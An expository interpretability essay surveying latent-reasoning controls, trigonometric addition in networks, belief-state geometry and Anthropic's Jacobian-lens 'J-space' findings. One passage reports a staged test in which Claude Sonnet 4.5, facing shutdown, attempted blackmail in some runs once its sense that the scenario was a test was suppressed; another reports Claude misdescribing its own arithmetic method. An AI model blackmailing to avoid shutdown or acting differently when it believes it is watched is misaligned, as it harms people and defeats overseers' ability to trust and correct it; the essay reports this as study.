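A pattern in the latent thoughts is evidence for a mechanism only if it disappears when the mechanism is absent. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) checked this for the two patterns that researchers cite most often, search on graphs and intermediate results in arithmetic. They trained GPT-2 separately on ProsQA and on GSM8k, with Coconut and with CODI, and added controls. One control, pause-as-thought, keeps Coconut's training stages but replaces the latent thoughts with learned tokens, so no vector is fed back. Another keeps the feedback but disturbs the order of the stages by drawing from a different stage 30% of the time.

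On the graphs, as Hao and colleagues had described, Coconut gave correct nodes higher probability and narrowed its spread over candidates as the number of thoughts increased. The pause model, which does not feed its vectors back, showed the same pattern. The model with disturbed stages, which does feed them back, showed the reverse, with probabilities that started high and fell with depth. The search-like pattern therefore seems to come from the order of training, and it does not require feeding vectors back.

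On arithmetic, the pause model's positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. In every model, later thoughts were much less likely to decode to the step at the same position in the chain. Thoughts rarely decoded to more than one intermediate result in any model, which is evidence against superposed thoughts in arithmetic.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent thoughts (or the pause tokens) when the models were tested:

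| GPT-2 model | Graphs | Graphs, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, disturbed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On graph problems, Coconut's thoughts make practically no difference. They also change so little between steps that the best prediction of each thought was a copy of the previous one. A breadth-first search has to add new nodes at every step, so this fits poorly with the claim that the thoughts carry out such a search.

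Coconut loses 28 points on arithmetic. Disruption probably explains some of this drop too, because the resulting 7.7% is well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. Surprisingly, the model in the last row does better without its thoughts. Its training had kept including the early stages, so it may have written out its steps when the thoughts were missing. That would explain why it came close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write out its steps.

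A further test checked whether the content of the latent thoughts matters by running a model on one problem, inserting vectors from its run on another, and measuring how far the output moved towards the other problem's. On graphs, inserting latent thoughts had no effect. On arithmetic, inserting all six together moved the output of Coconut and CODI further than inserting vectors at any other position did. With Llama-3.2-1B the result held for CODI, but inserting Coconut's thoughts moved the output very little, even though removing them cut its accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. That model seems to need something in those positions, but what it is doesn't seem to matter much. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result for the same combination supports this, since replacing its thoughts with average ones lowered accuracy by only 5.8 points.

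### A few directions that matter

To find out which part of a thought has the influence, Aswal and colleagues computed how the model's error would change if each thought moved slightly in any direction. Over many problems, a small set of directions $B$ accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. They split each thought $h$ into the part along those directions, $h^{B}$, and the rest, $h^{\perp}$, and rescaled the first part:

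$$h \;\leftarrow\; h^{\perp} + \alpha\, h^{B}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 deletes it. On arithmetic, this lowered the accuracy of every model, whereas deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. On graphs, deletion did no harm, but amplifying the sensitive directions strongly changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random ones. So even thoughts that a model can do without are able to sway it. (On arithmetic, amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as amplifying the sensitive ones, so only the deletions are informative there.)

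Correct intermediate results can be decoded from the pause model more often than from CODI, yet the pause model loses 5 points without its pause positions, while CODI loses 16 without its latent thoughts. How often correct numbers appear is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on them. The decoded numbers may still be real intermediate results, because a single pause position can use all of the network's layers to compute one. But finding the 30 or the 40 in the latent thoughts for Carmen's puzzles doesn't establish that the chain of latent thoughts produced it.

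Dilgren and Wiegreffe's recovered solutions are most vulnerable to this problem, because they come from decoding and from changes to the question. The swaps by Cywinski and colleagues are less vulnerable, because they intervened on the latent thoughts directly. Nobody has shown that the influential directions are the ones that decode to numbers, and Aswal and colleagues say they haven't identified what their directions mean.

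### Telling a mixture from a new unit

One way to find out is to check whether a thought's effect is the sum of its parts' effects. Let $F(x)$ be the score that the model gives some answer when the thought contains $x$, with everything else unchanged, and $F(0)$ the score when it contains none of the parts. For two parts $b$ and $c$, the interaction is

$$I = F(b + c) - F(b) - F(c) + F(0).$$

In the four-node graph, suppose that adding $b$ to the thought raises the score for "D can be reached" by 2, because an arrow leads from B to D, and that adding $c$ does nothing. If adding both raises it by 2, the interaction is zero and the thought behaves as a mixture. If adding both raises it by 5, later layers are responding to the combination, and a list of separate ingredients doesn't explain the extra 3. (All these numbers are invented.)

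An interaction doesn't prove that a thought contains a new concept, because mixtures of familiar concepts can produce one too. If arrows led to D from both B and C, either node alone would raise the score by 2, but the two together might also raise it by only 2, giving an interaction of −2. Rescaling also causes interactions, because adding $c$ at equal strength to a thought of fixed length shrinks the weight on $b$ from 1 to about 0.71. Researchers would need to measure how large interactions normally are in mixtures they have built themselves, and look for thoughts with much larger ones.

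The effects can also add up perfectly when one of the parts is unfamiliar, so a further test is to subtract the best short list of words from a latent thought and swap what remains between problems. If the swap changes nothing, the list was enough. Cywinski and colleagues did something close to this with their averaged latent thoughts, and on their templates no remainder specific to the problem measurably affected accuracy.

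If a leftover does affect the answers, the next step is to check whether the model reuses it. A unit should have the same effect wherever it occurs, whereas a blend of B and C that arises in one puzzle should have no particular role in the next. If a direction found in problems about puzzles and minutes is a unit, it should have the same effect in problems about eggs and dollars, and perhaps in tasks that aren't arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues found influential directions that are good candidates for this test, but they trained a separate model for each task, and the test requires one model trained on several.

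Repeated use can also turn a mixture of concepts into a single concept. "Brunch" began as a blend of breakfast and lunch, but people now treat it as a distinct meal with its own menus and hours. A model that often combines the same two concepts might similarly start to represent the mixture as one concept, with effects that neither original has. This concept would be new but still easy to explain.

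## Computations that mathematics describes and words do not

"Brunch" is easy to explain because people already know what breakfast and lunch are. Some of what networks compute has no such everyday description. For example, some networks add two numbers by turning them into angles. People wouldn't normally add this way, but researchers can write the procedure down in a few lines of trigonometry. It isn't obvious whether such cases count as human concepts or alien ones.

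### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 30 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those first and learned to solve the rest much later. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the network's weights how it does the addition.

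The network places each number on a circle. On circle $k$, the number $n$ gets the angle

$$\theta_k(n) = 360^\circ \times \frac{k\,n}{113},$$

so the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around that circle $k$ times. The network uses five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first, 100 lies at 140.18° and 30 at 258.05°, once we drop the full turns. The two angles add up to 398.23°, which is 38.23° past a full turn, and 17 lies at exactly that angle.

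What the network actually holds is the cosine and sine of each angle. It gets those of the sum from identities taught in school, such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

For 100 and 30 on the first circle, this is (−0.768)(−0.207) − (0.640)(−0.978), or about 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.23°.

To read off the answer, the network scores every candidate $c$ by how closely its angles match those of the sum:

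$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(\theta_k(a+b) - \theta_k(c)\big).$$

The table shows the scores of three candidate answers to 100 + 30. The scores weight all five circles equally, though the real network weights some more heavily than others.

| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
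| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first circle, 25 and 17 are at almost the same point, because eight steps come to almost exactly one full turn, but on the second they are on opposite sides. Only the right answer scores well on all five circles, just as waves reinforce one another at one point and cancel out elsewhere.

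Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output scores made its predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies cut its error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines without changing the network's accuracy. Keeping only the parts of the neurons' activity that depend on the sum $a+b$ cut the error by 77%. The network seems to have had some leftover computations that made its predictions worse overall.

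*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that an image generator trained to do modular addition with pictures of numbers also uses these identities to combine periodic features.

### Numbers on a helix

General language models add in a similar way, as in Goodfire's account of how Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These models place a number on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and also along a straight line. A circle stretched out along a line is a helix. For a number $a$, the description needs nine quantities:

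$$B(a) = \Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T} \;\text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big].$$

A fixed matrix turns these nine quantities into the model's full vector.

For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of ten, where neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, add up to the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle of a hundred, 129.6° plus 212.4° gives 342°, the position for 95. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94. The wider spacing on the circle of ten protects against this. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for accuracy, and compare the circles to decimal digits, which also repeat every 10, every 100 and so on.

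To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, such as 20 + 59, and inserted the vector that the formula predicts for 36. They measured how much this raised the score of 95, the answer to 36 + 59. At the best layer, averaged over many sums, the formula's vector raised the score of the new answer by 7.21, and the model's own vector raised it by 8.34. A curve built from powers of the number raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

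Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how GPT-J performs the central step, in which layers 14 to 18 take in the helices for the two numbers and produce a helix for their sum. They suspect that these layers use the same trigonometric identities. The helix also fits some other tasks less well. When the model multiplied by 1.5, the helix recovered 5.16 out of 7.86, while a purely statistical summary with as many dimensions recovered 6.65. The vectors must therefore contain something useful for multiplication that the helix leaves out.

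### Claude's two paths

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path through the network estimates the answer, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". The model combines the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

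When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced that answer too and found the same features active as before. Claude's account is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9 much as people do, but it doesn't carry the 1. The researchers' explanation is that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating the descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that it can't observe.

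Researchers tested the last-digit path causally in a different setting, a list of academic citations where Claude has to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the feature for 6 plus 9 is active here too. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9 = 18. The traces are incomplete, however, because the method can't show why the model attends to particular tokens.

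### Measuring a line of text

Much of the text in models' training data has lines of a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to compute how many characters the current line has, how many it can hold, and how long the next word is. If 42 of 50 characters are taken, "aluminum" won't fit, because the word and the space before it take up nine characters.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count as a position along a curve. The curve twists through six dimensions, which account for 95% of how the model's average state varies with the count. It is a compromise between a straight line, which would leave too little room to tell 150 counts apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would take up 150 dimensions.

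The model represents the current character count and the line's width as positions on two curves. To compare them, certain attention heads (units that each do part of a layer's attention) rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. Such a head responds strongly when, for example, between five and ten characters are left. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate of the remaining space. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

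Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions and found that predictions got much worse only where a line break was due. In a prompt with a count of 42, they also replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for other counts. Making this replacement in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### Keeping track of what is hidden

A model may also have to track something that, unlike the character count, the text never shows. For example, a machine might print 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeat. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first two digits they see are 1 and 0, then by Bayes' rule the machine is equally likely to be about to print its fixed 0 or its fixed 1, and it can't be about to print the random digit. The next digit is still as likely to be 0 as 1,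 as it was at the start, but the reader now knows more about the machine's position, which will help them predict later digits.

In general, if the row vector $\eta$ holds the probabilities of the hidden positions, then after seeing a symbol $x$ they become

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of printing $x$ while moving from each position to each other one, and dividing makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

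Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of machines like this one. When a machine has three hidden states, each set of probabilities over them is a point in a triangle. For one machine, the correct points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on the 80% of inputs that the researchers had held back, and the fractal did not appear when they shuffled which probabilities went with which input.

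Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network uses these probabilities, but later studies have. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), replacing a transformer's probabilities with those for a different sequence made it predict that sequence almost as well as it normally predicts the sequence it is given. Mixing the two sets gave predictions in between. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports similar swaps in Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model. The model's predictions moved towards the inserted probabilities, but inserting random ones had no such effect. These representations can also be curved, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that edits following the curve change a model's beliefs more cleanly than straight-line edits.

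### Huginn's orbits

These computations all take place in ordinary forward passes, but Huginn, the looped model, offers a possible example from latent reasoning. Geiping and colleagues plotted how its state for a single token changes from loop to loop, along the directions in which the states vary most. The states for many tokens settle at a fixed point. But in a GSM8k question that begins with Claire making a 3 egg omelette, the state for "3" keeps circling. In another prompt, the state for "wrong" drifts steadily in one direction, which might let the model count its loops.

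Geiping and colleagues suggest that the orbits could serve a similar purpose to the circles in modular addition, and their introduction describes the model as "rotating shapes in latent space for numerical computations". That goes well beyond the evidence. They saw the same orbits when they restarted the model from different random states, so the starting noise doesn't explain them. But they didn't change an orbit to see whether the answer changed, and orbits also appear on words such as "makes" and "thinks", where there are no numbers to add.

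The apparent orbits may just be slow convergence to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that each loop turns the state by 30° around a point and shrinks its distance from that point by 10%. After 12 loops the state has made a full turn but is still at 28% of its original distance, so its path looks like an orbit on a plot. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) raises this possibility and describes the role of the orbits as unresolved. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that orbits often occur together with convergence to a fixed point.

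Other measurements also favour slow settling. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that Huginn's loop is a contraction, meaning that it brings different states closer together each time. A strict contraction can't sustain an orbit indefinitely. Halving the number of loops raised prediction loss by only 0.0018 nats. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) asked Huginn for the capital of the country famous for sushi and could read "Tokyo" from its state by the second or third loop, and the answer stayed readable through all 16. Neither result rules out orbits that help with a few hard tokens, since their effect would barely show in an average over ordinary text, and recalling a capital city takes no arithmetic.

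Researchers could test this causally by rotating the state along its orbit at some loop and measuring the effect on the answer. If a tenth of a turn reliably changed a number by one, the comparison with modular addition would be justified.

### Are these human concepts?

The argument for counting these computations as human concepts is that mathematics is a human language and the descriptions are short. The formulas for modular addition fit on an index card, and anyone with a calculator can follow them. By the grades set out earlier, this makes rotation a describable concept. It is also a familiar one, since people add on a circle whenever they work out that a five-hour train journey starting at ten ends at three.

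Critics can reply that researchers found these descriptions because they already knew what the network was computing. Modular multiplication is an example. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicted that exact analysis beyond addition would be difficult, because not every operation has a known formula of this kind. Networks trained to multiply seemed to use every frequency at once, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers using the version of Fourier analysis that suits addition, and finds a simple pattern with the version that suits multiplication.

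The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 6:

$$3^1 = 3,\quad 3^2 = 2,\quad 3^3 = 6,\quad 3^4 = 4,\quad 3^5 = 5,\quad 3^6 = 1.$$

Modulo 7, 2 equals $3^2$ and 6 equals $3^3$, so their product is $3^{2+3} = 3^5$. This equals 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network can add the exponents by rotation.

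This network would have looked like a good candidate for alien reasoning before anyone tried the right tool, which weakens any inference from "nobody can describe it" to "it is alien". But the description relied heavily on knowing that the task was multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues also made little progress when they first probed for the line length because, as they later realised, they were looking for different quantities from the ones the model represents cleanly. Automatic labelling doesn't solve this problem yet. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which looks for the same curve in openly available models, finds that automatic labels often miss what a feature does in the counting.

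Critics can also point out that the model doesn't accurately describe its own method, as when Claude says it adds by carrying. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to learn how a model reasons by asking it. It is much weaker evidence that the concepts are alien, because people can't explain how they keep their balance on a bicycle either, and physicists describe that with equations.

These computations seem to count as human concepts, because the objections are about how hard a description is to find, and the definition requires only that people could understand it. The examples don't show how common describable computations are, because researchers publish the cases they have managed to describe. A list of successes would look much the same whether most of a network's computations were describable or only a few.

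### The three standards applied to addition

Behavioural equivalence is the easiest of the three standards to meet, but a description can still fail it. Schoolbook addition, with 113 subtracted from any total of 113 or more, gives the same answer as the modular network on nearly every sum. Plain schoolbook addition isn't equivalent to GPT-J, which gets 19.5% of its sums wrong. For 36 + 59, Claude's account of carrying leads to the same answer as its real method, but it fails as a summary because it misdescribes that method.

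A good lossy summary is that the network turns the numbers into angles, adds the angles and finds the number at the resulting angle. This is true and causal tests support it, but it omits which circles the network uses.

The text "17" is an even shorter and nearly faithful paraphrase of the modular network's state after it has added 100 and 30. A program given the five circles can turn 17 back into the cosines and sines that the output layer uses, and the network did slightly better when its neurons carried only information of this kind. Its probabilities did change a little, so the match isn't exact. The state therefore represents an ordinary number, but the network encodes and computes that number in a strange way. In GPT-J, the helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the model's own vector, so it is still only a summary of that vector.

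This matters for the latent thoughts that vocabulary projection decodes as 30 or 40. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite earlier work that found periodic components were critical for addition in a fine-tuned GPT-2, the model used in many Coconut experiments. A latent thought decoded as 30 may well lie on circles too, but its content would still be 30.

### Beyond arithmetic

Arithmetic is unusually easy to study. Researchers know the variables in advance, each sum has one right answer, and Nanda and colleagues could check every possible input. Researchers found the helix and the counting curve by ordering the model's states by a known number and looking at the shape. When a model judges whether a customer's story is believable, researchers have no such number to order the states by, and the model may be combining dozens of considerations that no one has listed. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their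 geometric method gets difficult when the quantities are this hard to specify.

The theory behind belief states applies in principle to any text, but Shai and colleagues tested it only on processes with three to five hidden states. For natural language, they expect the full set of probabilities to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A model would have to compress the probabilities, and nobody knows what information it would keep. Researchers also couldn't calculate the correct probabilities to compare with the model's.

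Some tasks may also have no compact solution to find. Addition has an exact, compact solution that training can discover, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that even the Fourier method is specific to modular addition. Judging a story, by contrast, may rely only on thousands of small rules of thumb. A full description would then be extremely long, even if each rule were ordinary.

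## Word-like representations inside an ordinary forward pass

Researchers can look at which words a hidden state makes a model more likely to write, even when they have no known quantity for ordering the model's states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) developed a tool for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They applied it to Claude Opus 4.5 while the model was reading search results that an auditing program had made up. The top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", although the model's reply didn't mention the results.

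The Claude models in this study are ordinary language models, which run their layers once per token and don't feed vectors back as input. The findings therefore concern the terms a model uses to work things out before it writes its next token. They apply to latent reasoning only under further assumptions.

### The Jacobian lens

Vocabulary projection treats every hidden state as if it were ready for the unembedding matrix. That is roughly true near the top of the network, but lower down it often yields meaningless fragments. The Jacobian lens allows for what the remaining layers do to a vector. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a very small change to the vector in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ changes the final vectors at that position and all later ones. They then averaged the results over positions and over a thousand passages of text:

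$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

$J_\ell$ is a grid of numbers. Each entry gives the average change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. If $w_i$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $i$, then

$$v_i = J_\ell^{\top} w_i$$

is the direction in layer $\ell$ that, on average, most raises the score of token $i$, either immediately or later in the text. There is one such direction for every token in the vocabulary. Apart from some rescaling, the lens reads a hidden state $h$ by ranking the tokens by $v_i \cdot h$. Vocabulary projection is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves vectors unchanged.

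The averaging separates a general readiness to produce a word from the use that one context makes of a vector. Suppose a push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in a nature article and by 1 in a quiz. A push in another direction raises it by 3 in the quiz but lowers it by 3 in the article. The first effect averages 1.5 and the second averages zero, so only the first contributes to the direction for "spider". (These numbers are invented.)

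Including later positions also matters, because a lens based only on the next word could easily miss facts that the model has retrieved. Neel Nanda (2026), who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the fact that he played basketball, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

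Gurnee and colleagues also compared the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. On a question that requires thinking of Mars to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens shows "red" from about a third of the way up the network. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens predicts the next token less accurately than either of the other methods, but on two-step questions, deleting its direction for the intermediate step disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting theirs.

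### The J-space

A vector belongs to the J-space if it is a sum of a few of these directions with no negative weights:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k.$$

Gurnee and colleagues usually set $k$ at 25 or less, because they found about 25 directions active above chance at a typical position. Without a limit, the directions could add up to almost any vector, as with mixtures of token embeddings. The limit makes it possible to split any hidden state into the nearest point in the J-space, which I will call its word-like part, and a remainder. The word-like part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's hidden states.

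### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each hidden state lies along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and exchanged the two amounts:

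$$h' = h + (c_{\mathrm{spider}} - c_{\mathrm{ant}})(v_{\mathrm{ant}} - v_{\mathrm{spider}}).$$

If the amounts are 0.8 and 0.1, for example, they become 0.1 and 0.8, and everything else in the vector stays the same. After the swap the model answers 6.

On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken intermediate made the matching answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" already contains some of "8", so that the swap changes the answer without any second step.

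Nanda considers a variant of this worry, that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" and never represent France separately. He thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely. But in his tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some questions, so the worry may be justified in individual cases.

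A model can also use a single direction for several purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" direction for the "China" one, the model's answers about the capital, language and continent all changed to match. This is much better evidence for a human concept than a word on a list, because people also use the concept of a country to answer all these questions. However, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Doubling their strength raised the overall total to 101.

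The method also works on judgements. In one staged test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers deleted the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model's suspicion was therefore in a word-like form and affected what it did, although it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the deletion.

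### How much depends on the word-like part

These swaps don't show that the J-space is special, since other directions might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without using the lens. For a sport such as rugby, they took the model's hidden state after "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its word-like part, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest.

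In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category and name it, and a swap counted as a success if the new item entered the model's five most likely outputs. A second experiment used two-step questions and counted a swap as a success only if the new answer ranked first. Its vectors were built from prompts that imply the same intermediate in different ways, and their word-like part accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

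| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| Word-like part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the word-like part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming result is partly circular, because the lens selects directions for their power to make the model produce a word. The result for two-step questions is more informative, because the swapped concept never appears in the output and the test is whether a later step uses it to reach a different word. The remainder's 28% falls to 6% when the word-like part can't change, so most of the remainder's effect comes from later layers recovering the concept and writing it into the J-space.

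A small share of the variance can thus contain most of the information an answer depends on. But this holds only for the computations tested, and other computations give a very different result.

### What the model does without it

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's name for another in the model's internal representations. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when continuing the passage and detected a French sentence inserted partway through. The word "Spanish" was about equally visible through the lens in all these tasks, so only the swaps showed in which tasks the model used it.

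Line breaking gave a similar result. The model tracks the length of a line, which the earlier study found was represented along a curve, and it breaks lines in the right place without number words appearing in the lens. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the break. When the model was asked for the line's length, number words did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When the model had to give only the first letter of the count, the swap changed "F" to "S", even though the model never wrote a number.

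The same quantity can therefore be available in two forms, only one of them word-like. Similarly, a past-tense sentence strongly activates a tense detector built from the remainder, while "past" ranks low in the lens's output. Line length and tense are ordinary human concepts, so a representation can lie outside the J-space without being alien. Many of the other features outside it track bookkeeping details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. These can be described too, but they come from the features that researchers managed to label.

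A broader experiment deleted the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words the model was likely to write next. When the deletion covered a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions and on judgements of sentiment or grammar barely declined. Summaries and translations became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as "deleting the J-space entirely", which is an overstatement because the experiment removed only ten directions at a time, and only in some layers.

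The same deletion hurt performance on GSM8k problems much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If they are right, this is the finding most relevant to latent reasoning, because it suggests that the steps a model leaves unwritten still take a word-like form.

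The evidence for numbers is mixed. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, the same steps a schoolchild would take. Yet none of the 48 swaps of number words worked. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a number may not align with the direction for the number's token. The second explanation is plausible because other models use circular representations of numbers for addition.

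### Are the concepts human because the labels are?

The Jacobian lens can return only tokens. If a model used a concept that no token names, the lens would miss it or return loosely related words. A list of familiar words is therefore weak evidence that the model's concepts are familiar. The swaps are better evidence, but they all used questions whose intermediate step people could already name. They show that models use human concepts on such questions, but can't show how often models use other kinds of concepts.

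The Jacobian lens can miss even ordinary concepts. On a question that depends on photosynthesis, it shows only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a second tool, the template lens, by averaging the model's hidden states just before each of about 12,700 common words. It found "photosynthesis", and using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. The Jacobian lens had failed here because of how the vocabulary divides words, which has nothing to do with whether a concept is human. But the template lens also starts from a list of words, so it can't detect a concept that nobody has named.

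A third tool, the oracle lens, replaces the list with a model trained to propose short phrases that together reconstruct a hidden state. On Haiku 4.5, these phrases accounted for 31% of the variance, after rescaling, at positions in Haiku's replies. The other 69% may be bookkeeping, content that needs longer phrases, or something less like human concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of the top tokens at some positions. They say these readouts may be noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. The last two groups could include alien abstractions. They haven't measured how common such readouts are. The lens also finds almost nothing readable in the first third of the network, and nobody knows whether the lens or the network is responsible.

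Like vocabulary projection, the lens gives evidence about the units of a model's reasoning but not about how the model combines them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from many different thoughts, and the researchers think the model may combine them in ways that a list can't show.

Even the units may be larger than single words. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suspect that the method inflates the figure of 25 active concepts, because several tokens may describe facets of one object or scene. They helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the paper, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once through a "global workspace" of limited capacity.

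An experiment with lists of words supports Dehaene and Naccache. When the words were unrelated, only about six were visible at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words were animals, nearly the whole list became visible once the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The tokens together seem to stand for the category "animal". People recognise this category immediately, but another cluster of familiar words could stand for a category that no one has named.

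Nanda also thinks the tokens approximate whatever concepts the model uses. He explains a shared store of concepts without mentioning words. If many parts of a network write a concept and many others read it, they all need to use the same direction for it, much as parts of a program need a common interface. When only one part reads what another writes, the two can use an encoding that no other part shares.

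Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the shared directions correspond to words because a language model's outputs are words, and perhaps because its inputs are too. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual component. If this explanation is right, the J-space results from training on human text, and the convergence argument isn't needed to explain it.

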